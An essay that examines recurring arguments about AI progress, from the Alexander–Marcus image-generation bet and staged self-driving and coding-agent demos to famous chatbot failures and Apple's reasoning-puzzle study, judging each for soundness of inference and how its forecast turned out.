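# Recurring Rhetorical Moves in Arguments about AI Progress, and How Well They Have Held Up

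## The moves and how to test them

People have argued about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. The systems now change every few months, but the arguments change much less. Optimists, who expect faster progress than sceptics do, often say that next year's model will fix this year's flaw, while sceptics often say that the flaw shows something is missing. Each label applies only to a particular dispute, so the same person can be an optimist about mathematics and a sceptic about robots. Both optimists and sceptics can think AI dangerous or harmless.

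A $100 bet involved several of these arguments. In June 2022, OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and it often gave features to the wrong figure. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a few months of research would fix such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed. There were five awkward prompts with ten images for each, and Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best available model got at least one image wholly right for three of the five.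 On the day, OpenAI's GPT-4o managed all five. Alexander described this as AI mastering "compositionality", the fitting of parts into the right whole, and teased his opponents about their lost goalposts. A day later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of this kind of AI, replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He had asked GPT-4o for a stage with a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, among others, and got four wrong pictures in a row.

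### Moves and hidden premises

A move is an argument pattern that recurs across speakers and years, whatever the AI system. Examples include "the next model will fix it" and "it fails at this, so it lacks that". Alexander's remark about goalposts and Marcus's insistence that passing a test differs from having the ability are also moves, because both can be applied to systems other than DALL-E 2. In 2022, Alexander's commenters dismissed such systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that stitch together likely-sounding words without understanding. Four years later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly used the phrase in the headline of a blog post about a mathematical proof.

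Rhetorical moves are short because they leave out assumptions. Vitor argued that because DALL-E 2 mixed up the parts of a scene, only something close to general intelligence would sort them out. This assumes that no simpler mechanism could do it. Logicians call an argument with a hidden premise like this an enthymeme. Most ordinary reasoning works this way, and it isn't a fault in itself, but the hidden premise is often what people disagree about. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later graded the pictures, identified Alexander's hidden premise as the scaling hypothesis. This holds that more data and computing power will largely remove today's errors without a fundamentally different kind of model.

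Two people who spell out their claims sometimes find that they disagree less than they thought. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and a colleague would find plenty of failures in GPT-4's reasoning within a day of getting access to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win. Alexander's claim that particular errors get fixed and Marcus's claim that new ones stay easy to find can both be true.

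Overclaiming means stating that AI systems can do more than the evidence shows. Scott Alexander did this in his September 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three successes for Google's Imagen, but Surge AI's evaluators looked at the same pictures and counted one. Underclaiming means stating that AI systems can do less than the evidence shows. The language researcher Samuel Bowman has warned that critics of hype are prone to it.

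### Two verdicts

Suppose a chess club is about to match a computer program against its champion. One member says the program will win because its name has seven letters. Another says it will lose because it has lost all forty earlier games against the champion and nobody has changed it since. On the day, the champion has flu, blunders a rook and loses. The first member was right despite a worthless argument. The second member reasoned well and should reason the same way next time, even though the prediction was wrong.

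Most arguments about AI progress go from evidence to a forecast that the evidence doesn't guarantee, so each one needs two verdicts. The inference verdict is whether the evidence available at the time supported the conclusion, and it can be sound, weak or invalid. A sound inference can still have a false conclusion, unlike a sound argument in logic. A weak inference has some evidence behind it, but too little for the confidence of the claim. An invalid inference would fail even if everyone accepted the evidence. The outcome verdict is whether later events bore out the conclusion, showed that it had the right direction but the wrong date, refuted it, or have left it open.

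A fair judgment of an inference uses only what people knew when they made it, so the images GPT-4o produced in 2025 don't make an argument from 2022 any better or worse. By that standard, Vitor's inference was weak. The failures were real, but they came from one newly released system and were little evidence of what its successors could not do.

Outcomes need a different test, which is whether they match the wording and date the speaker gave. Alexander originally guessed that the problem would go away within months, but by Surge AI's grading the best image models still managed only one of the five prompts in September 2022 and two in January 2024. He was right that the models would improve but wrong about how soon. His later bet allowed three years, and that forecast proved correct.

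A prediction with a deadline fails if the event happens after that deadline. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a community forecast of 90% but resolved No. Success came about a year and a half later, but that doesn't make those forecasts good.

A claim with no date counts as untested, however well it seems to fit the trend, because there is no day by which it could have failed. A flat "never" is a partial exception, since one counterexample refutes it. Vitor's claim about "truly solving this" had neither a date nor a test until the bet supplied both, and it proved false on the terms both bettors accepted. Someone who insists on the word "truly" can still dispute that result, which is a good reason to agree on terms in advance.

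Marcus's 2025 reply mostly holds up under the same rules. He was right that success on five prompts that had been public for three years does not establish mastery, and Alexander's own post shows GPT-4o failing a more crowded scene. Marcus had weaker evidence for his suggestion of contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers had entered the model's training data. GPT-4o failed on new scenes, but these were also harder, with unusual numbers of heads and limbs, so difficulty could explain the failures. Marcus himself reported that the model got a new prompt of roughly the original difficulty right (a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a basketball on a frisbee, each in a stated colour). He then predicted that clear failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The forecast is checkable and still open.

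### The technical minimum

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains.

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building an AI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer. Reasoning models are trained this way to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought",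 before they answer, so they use more computing power on each question.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's files, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

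Capability here means being able to do a task at least sometimes, and reliability means doing it nearly every time. An optimist and a sceptic discussing the same system can each cite whichever of the two supports their view.

### What the best systems could do, 2020 to 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that covers most of this period. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

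In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs on request, but its fluency did not make it very useful. Two years later the blog Nintil remarked that people still had not done much with it, apart from Codex, a descendant that wrote computer code.

DALL-E 2 came out in 2022, and ChatGPT followed at the end of the year. According to AI Directory's summary of METR's examples, the best language models at the time could handle tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

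During 2024, image models could produce attractive pictures but still miss a requested detail, such as a key in a raven's mouth. Agents struggled with long tasks. According to the International AI Safety Report's summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour in February 2026, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

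Progress then sped up. In 2025 reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison dates the next change to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents useful for daily work. Until then, he recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he had to correct their mistakes too often for them to save time. METR's time horizon for GPT-5, from August 2025, is about two and a quarter hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, it is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). It was fair to say that month both that AI could do 12-hour tasks at even odds and that it could do half-hour tasks "reliably". A newer model accounts for some of the gap, and the difference between capability and reliability probably accounts for much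 of the rest. METR lists no figure for several later models, including GPT-5.5, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's Claude models. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. The proof prompted the parrot joke. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that when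 somebody at dinner the night before asked whether a proof would take several more years, he advised against being sure of such things.

Few people can read the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is about 60,000 pages long and that many mathematicians doubt they can learn much from a proof nobody follows. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work over months. He added that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. That is a separate claim, and inferring it from Alpöge's role assumes that the AI would have failed without his guidance.

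### Earlier lists

People have long collected arguments about AI that they consider bad. In 1950, Alan Turing listed objections to the idea of thinking machines, with replies. Two recent collections come from opposite sides of the debate.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote hers to explain why the field keeps swinging between confidence and disappointment. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, names four fallacies:

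1. Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step along the road. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the first-step fallacy.
2. Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. Machines have often found it the other way round, mastering chess well before they could cross a crowded pavement.
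3. Human words for what programs do can be taken at face value. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a piece of code UNDERSTAND, and suggested that its author call it G0034 and then try to convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension".
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power plus the right software will do, with no need for a body or for feelings.

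In a talk a few months earlier she had counted five. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes the extra one as the belief that intelligence can exist in a pure form, free of any particular creature's biases and goals. Her paper includes most of that idea in the fourth.

Mitchell's list of fallacies has held up unevenly. The warning against wishful mnemonics is advice about word choice, so later events can't overturn it. Mitchell illustrated the second fallacy with examples of what is hardest for machines, including carrying on a conversation, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The fourth is as much a thesis about minds as a criticism of other people's reasoning, and many researchers would dispute it.

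The other collection, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), criticises the arguments of people who doubt that AI is dangerous, and sorts them by the error the two authors see in each. Some sceptics say that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, or that we can't prepare for it yet because nobody understands intelligence or consciousness. Others say that wars and climate change should come first, or that the kind of AI people fear is impossible. Only some of these arguments concern the speed of progress. The claim that other problems matter more, for example, could be right or wrong however fast AI advances.

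Both collections include a quip by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said that calling early programs progress towards AI was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell quotes it with approval, while Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote it from her paper as an example of how sceptics trivialise progress.

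## Arguments from a single impressive demonstration

The first-step fallacy is the belief that every impressive program is a step towards general intelligence. The logician Bar-Hillel named it when criticising the AI optimism of the 1960s. Stuart Dreyfus joked that it was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In the definition that Mitchell quotes, Hubert Dreyfus stressed that believers count any improvement in a program as progress "no matter how trivial". He also said that climbing a hill gives nobody any assurance of reaching the sky. Calling a demonstration a first step assumes that further steps will lead to general intelligence, and the demonstration itself is no evidence that they will.

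Knowing that a forecast rests on a single impressive demonstration doesn't settle much about whether it will hold up, as two of Mitchell's examples show. Commentators hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and later called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue's method, a very fast search through chess positions, has little to do with today's language models, while GPT-3's method led to ChatGPT within two and a half years. The inference was weak both times, but the forecast about GPT-3 has held up much better. People who had good grounds for optimism about GPT-3 got them from the scaling hypothesis, not from the demonstration. A bad argument for a conclusion is also not evidence against it, so Hubert Dreyfus overreached in the opposite direction when he concluded that there was no reason to think AI was even possible.

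### From one success to a dependable product

A narrower version of the move turns up more often: "it did this once, so dependable products are near". It concerns the same task throughout, with no leap from chess to general intelligence. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The system did the task in the demo.
2. It did so without hidden help, and its makers didn't pick the run from a pile of failures.
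3. A success rate good enough for a demo is close to the rate that customers need.
4. Engineers know how to fix the remaining faults, and can do it quickly.

An audience can see only the first of these.

Sceptics often make the opposite argument, that the demo was staged or cherry-picked, so the ability is not real. This assumes that people stage or select demos only when the system can't do the task at all. For cherry-picking, that is plainly false. A team that posts the best of fifty runs must have had one good run, so the accusation is a reason to doubt only the system's reliability. A staged demo is no evidence of either capability or reliability, so it should leave viewers' beliefs unchanged. The sceptic's evidence is often a good reason not to buy the product yet, but it doesn't show that the ability is not real.

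### The arithmetic of long tasks

The third premise fails worst on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and the system has a probability p of getting each one right. If errors are independent and the system never repairs one, its probability of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Success per step | Success on 20 steps | Task length at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
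| 95% | 36% | 13 to 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail a customer about two times in three on a 20-step task. Yet in three attempts, its makers would have a 74% chance of filming at least one clean run.

The sum misleads when errors cluster. Imagine an agent that misreads the instructions on one job in 20, gets every step of that job wrong, and does the other 19 perfectly. Its average success per step is 95%, and it finishes 95% of its jobs, not 36%. (Trying again may not help on the bad job, though, because the agent may misread it the same way.)

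An agent's ability to recover from errors matters even more. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five, only 1% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The calculation can also overestimate the agent's chance of success, since one unnoticed early error can spoil later steps. People who quote a per-step error rate have seldom measured it or even agreed on what counts as a step.

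Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the same gap from experience as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. By his estimate, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years at Tesla. He said he was very unimpressed by demos, though a little less so when he could interact with them himself.

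Karpathy offered this rule of thumb as a reason for patience, and it has no measurements behind it. Taken literally, it is also rather encouraging. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, then that effort makes feasible tasks about ten times longer each time, as the last two rows of the table show.

Patel raised the usual objection with Karpathy, that self-driving was slow because its failures do so much harm. He said human drivers go about 400,000 miles, or seven years, between mistakes, and few coding agents need to be that reliable. Karpathy replied that serious software does need to be, because one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. For ordinary programming, Patel's objection has held up better. Programmers can test and review code before they release it, so mistakes do little harm until then, and according to Willison, coding agents became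 useful for daily work the following month. Karpathy's reply still holds for code that nobody checks.

### Self-driving cars

Karpathy says a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, according to an NBC News report quoted by Human Progress. In about 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close.

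Mitchell lists a 2015 *Guardian* headline predicting that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and a 2016 *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company would have over a million cars with full self-driving within a year. All three forecasts failed, although Waymo opened a small driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020.

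Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was open in 14 cities by September 2026. A small public service opened about six years after Karpathy's ride, and Waymo reached half a million weekly rides about twelve years after it. The forecasters of 2015 to 2019 could point to real drives, but they had no evidence about reliability in millions of ordinary cars, so their inference was weak. They were right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date.

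Karpathy wouldn't call the job finished even now. He counts self-driving as done when people no longer need a driving licence, and he warned that remote staff do more than passengers realise. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote team helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, an average ride of 4.25 miles needs help about once in 50. The cars had 6 collisions per million miles, counting any contact however minor. So they covered roughly 99.5% of miles without help and 99.9994% without a collision. Part of the difference is that a car that stops for help has turned a possible accident into a delay.

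Tesla has taken longer. In mid-2025 Musk said its robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. A year later they ran in a handful of cities in Texas and Florida. Paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles in them with no safety monitor in the car, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), compared with more than 220 million autonomous miles for Waymo. Tesla's total had passed a million by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In October the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Musk's 2019 forecast, which gave a timeline of one year, is still unmet after seven.

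### Staged and edited demos

Tesla also made the best-documented staged demo in the field. In October 2016 it released a video of a Model X driving on city streets and a highway, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the company made its self-driving demonstration video when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash (Claims Journal, 2023). The car followed a route that the team had already chosen and mapped in 3D. Drivers took over during test runs, and a car trying to park itself hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy defended the video by saying it was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. But the caption claimed that the car was driving itself, rather than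 presenting the video as a concept film.

The ability did arrive, nearly ten years later and in a limited form. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's Austin robotaxis appeared to be running without supervision in August 2026. Sceptics were right in 2016 that customers' cars couldn't do what the video showed, as the testimony confirms, but anyone who concluded that Tesla would never manage it was wrong. Their evidence gave no indication of what Tesla's cars would be able to do later.

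Google's Gemini video of December 2023 was less deceptive, and the ability it exaggerated arrived much sooner. The video seemed to show the Gemini model chatting aloud, live, about a duck as somebody drew it. Google had actually given the model still frames and typed prompts, then cut the delays and shortened the answers. It disclosed these edits in a note with the video and confirmed the rest when a journalist asked. The model could interpret the pictures, but Google had staged the live conversation. By the spring of 2025, its phone app let people talk to Gemini about whatever the camera was pointing at.

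Suspicion of an impressive demonstration is still a reasonable starting point. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) sorts 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI products did harm by failing to work, and one of its categories is "falsified or overstated capabilities." The paper covers only failures, however, so it can't be used to estimate how often impressive demonstrations are misleading.

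### Software agents

The startup Cognition launched an agent called Devin in March 2024. Cognition promised a fully autonomous software engineer that could debug old code, deploy whole applications and train AI models, according to the research lab Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). In one video, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a veteran developer with a YouTube channel, replied that Devin had not done the advertised job and had itself introduced some of the errors it fixed. The person who had posted the job then backed Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

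Devin went on general sale that December for $500 a month, which let outsiders test it properly. Tangermann reports in *Blame Devin* that Answer.AI's team gave it 20 tasks and counted 14 failures, three inconclusive results and three successes. An engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, spent $212 on ten tasks and got one full success and one partial success. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes that result as disappointing. These samples are too small to estimate a success rate precisely (three out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 5% to 36%), but they are enough to show that Devin could not replace an engineer.

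Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer recommended expecting Devin to do 30 to 50% of the work and splitting a big function into smaller ones that it could test one at a time. The arithmetic above also supports splitting the work, since shorter chains of steps fail less often.

If Willison's date is right, coding agents became worth using every day about 20 months after Devin's launch. So the optimists of March 2024 drew a weak inference from a misleading video but were right about the direction of progress, and their timing was off by far less than that of the self-driving forecasters.

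Outside software the gap looks wider. In August 2026 a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked ten predictions made that January about what AI would do during the year. One was that an agent would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including invitations, food and cake. Every component seemed to exist, but the forecaster couldn't confirm that any agent had done the whole job, and marked the prediction unclear. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. The forecaster expected poor reliability and judgment to hurt agents badly on a real project that size.

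In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel. This seems to defy the arithmetic of compounding errors. A project of 10,000 steps, with a 99.9% chance of success on each and no repairs, would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. The agents did better because Carlini gave them extensive tests, so they could find out when something had broken and fix it. Carlini also listed the compiler's limitations. It relied on an established compiler, GCC, for a piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than GCC's did even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

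A month earlier Cursor, which makes a code editor, had announced that its agents had written a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of" worked. Developers who downloaded the code reported that it wouldn't compile as published and that it used existing libraries for jobs such as reading HTML. Cursor then repaired the build. Both projects were experiments that neither company offered for sale, so there is no interval between demo and product to measure. But both companies published the code, so outsiders could find the faults within days, which nobody could do with Devin's video.

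### The Erdős announcement

A genuine demonstration can also mislead if the person announcing it describes it wrongly. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had helped with ten problems "listed as open" on the site and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, described this as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

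Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had searched the literature well and found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. He had implicitly assumed that nobody had solved the problems listed as open on Bloom's site, but "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. A literature search could have caught the error before Weil posted.

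Critics then generalised from the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". A false announcement is good evidence of how carefully a company checks its announcements, but poor evidence of what its models will do next. This one didn't even show that GPT-5 was useless to mathematicians, since the man who kept the list hadn't known about the papers it found. Olson gave no date or test for the claim, so later events can't strictly refute it. But later results did contradict anyone who took the episode as proof that language models could only look up old mathematics. Within ten months, by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen questions that really were open, according to Planned Obsolescence, and formal proof checkers had verified the results.

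## Arguments from a single embarrassing failure

Sceptics have their own version of the impressive demo, in which somebody asks a chatbot an easy question, posts the silly answer and concludes that such systems can't reason. One failure shows that the system isn't perfectly reliable, but the sceptic treats it as proof that the system lacks the ability altogether.

All that the sceptic has observed is that one model failed one prompt on one date. Getting from there to "systems of this kind cannot do it" takes three more premises:

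1. Other prompts would fail too, including other wordings of the same question.
2. More effort would not help. The model would still fail with clearer instructions, more time to reason or a tool such as a calculator.
3. Later models, built in broadly the same way, would fail as well.

Anyone with access to the model can check the premises about prompts and effort in an afternoon. Nobody can check the premise about later models when the argument is made, so it needs either a proof or a long record of models failing to improve.

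Posted failures have the same selection effect as posted demos. The person who shares one bad answer may have discarded thirty good ones. Some researchers build tests this way, asking people to write questions until the model gets one wrong and keeping only the questions it missed. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that if a model makes any errors, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero. Someone could also build such a test for a careful person, because human judges often disagree about the right answer. These tests can be useful for finding weaknesses, but readers can infer almost nothing from the scores about how much the model can do.

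### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say. A tired person who gets lost in a long sentence hasn't forgotten English grammar. A model can likewise fail a question it is able to answer, and it can pass one it isn't able to answer by repeating an answer from its training data.

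An optimist can abuse this distinction by treating every success as competence and every failure as a slip, so that no test could ever count against the model. A fair test names the condition that supposedly interfered and removes it. If a confusing prompt caused the failure, the model should succeed with a clear one, and if it still fails, that explanation was wrong.

People also tend to cite a system's limitations without saying when they were found. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension programs. The strongest one they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of their test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69. Yet Bowman found an award-winning 2020 paper citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". He also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models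 from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96%.

### What became of the famous failures

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. To illustrate, they gave GPT-2 a cry for help from somebody chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, and its continuations were useless. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they suggested that such sums were beyond any pure language model. By the time the paper appeared in July, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3, a pure language model and a scaled-up GPT-2, got every two-digit addition in its tests right when the prompt contained worked examples, though only about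 a quarter of four-digit additions. This refuted their claim about arithmetic, which was a weak inference, but their main argument, about meaning, didn't depend on these tests.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different example to the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this, so that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT, which then worked only with text, could answer the question by the end of that year. That refuted his flat "never". The hidden premise was that a fact must be spelled out somewhere before a model can pick it up. (After the interview it was spelled out, which makes the original question a poor test of later models. They do well on fresh questions of the same simple kind, though, so the improvement wasn't confined to tables.)

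In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. Within days a writer on the forum LessWrong gave the same model the questions again, with an instruction to flag any that made no sense, and it flagged them. Hofstadter had shown that GPT-3 didn't challenge silly questions unprompted, which is a real fault in a product, but he hadn't shown that it couldn't recognize them. Later chatbots usually object to such questions without being told to, though the broader tendency to answer without knowing has lasted much longer.

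Image models took three years to draw the five famous prompts in Scott Alexander's bet correctly, and the improvement extended beyond those prompts. GPT-4o also drew Marcus's new nightclub scene correctly, though it still failed on more crowded scenes.

Letter-counting has the messiest history. In the summer of 2024, people noticed that leading chatbots said "strawberry" contains two r's. The models read tokens, not letters, so they have to recall how a word is spelled, and a spelling mistake is weak evidence about their reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released that September, got the answer by working through the word letter by letter. That method works for any word, but models don't always use it. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users found that it could say "blueberry" has three b's. By then "strawberry" was useless as a test because the question and its answer were all over the internet,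 and a new word of the same length was a much better one.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple made a much more careful case than a screenshot. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make bigger one notch at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the work.
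- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless their own is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts per model at each size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored about zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not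 help. The paper concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

In the *Guardian*, Marcus cited the Tower of Hanoi results as evidence of fundamental limits. Within days, others had found problems with the experiment.

**Output limits.** Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, calculated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, so it needs more than 300,000 tokens, about five times the models' output limit. A 12-disk solution fits within the limit, and an 8-disk one takes only about 2,600 tokens. After correcting a first version that overestimated the tokens needed, Lawsen argued that the models were choosing to stop early. Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, saw something like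 this when he reran the puzzle. With nine disks or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct method and then printed a wrong list of moves.

A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across the river under these rules. The experiment included such cases and scored the models as failing them. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those solutions are far shorter, but few legal sequences of moves reach them, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

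Instead of asking for every move, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. Still, writing a correct program takes an understanding of the method, which the collapse seemed to call into question.

Apple's researchers replied in a revised version of the paper, which dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they showed that the output limit couldn't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model ran short of space. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with randomness. On River Crossing,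 models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Chan also pointed out that models did much better on that small puzzle under its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it was about actors and agents. This suggests that they had memorised some answers, and Apple deserves credit for changing the names.

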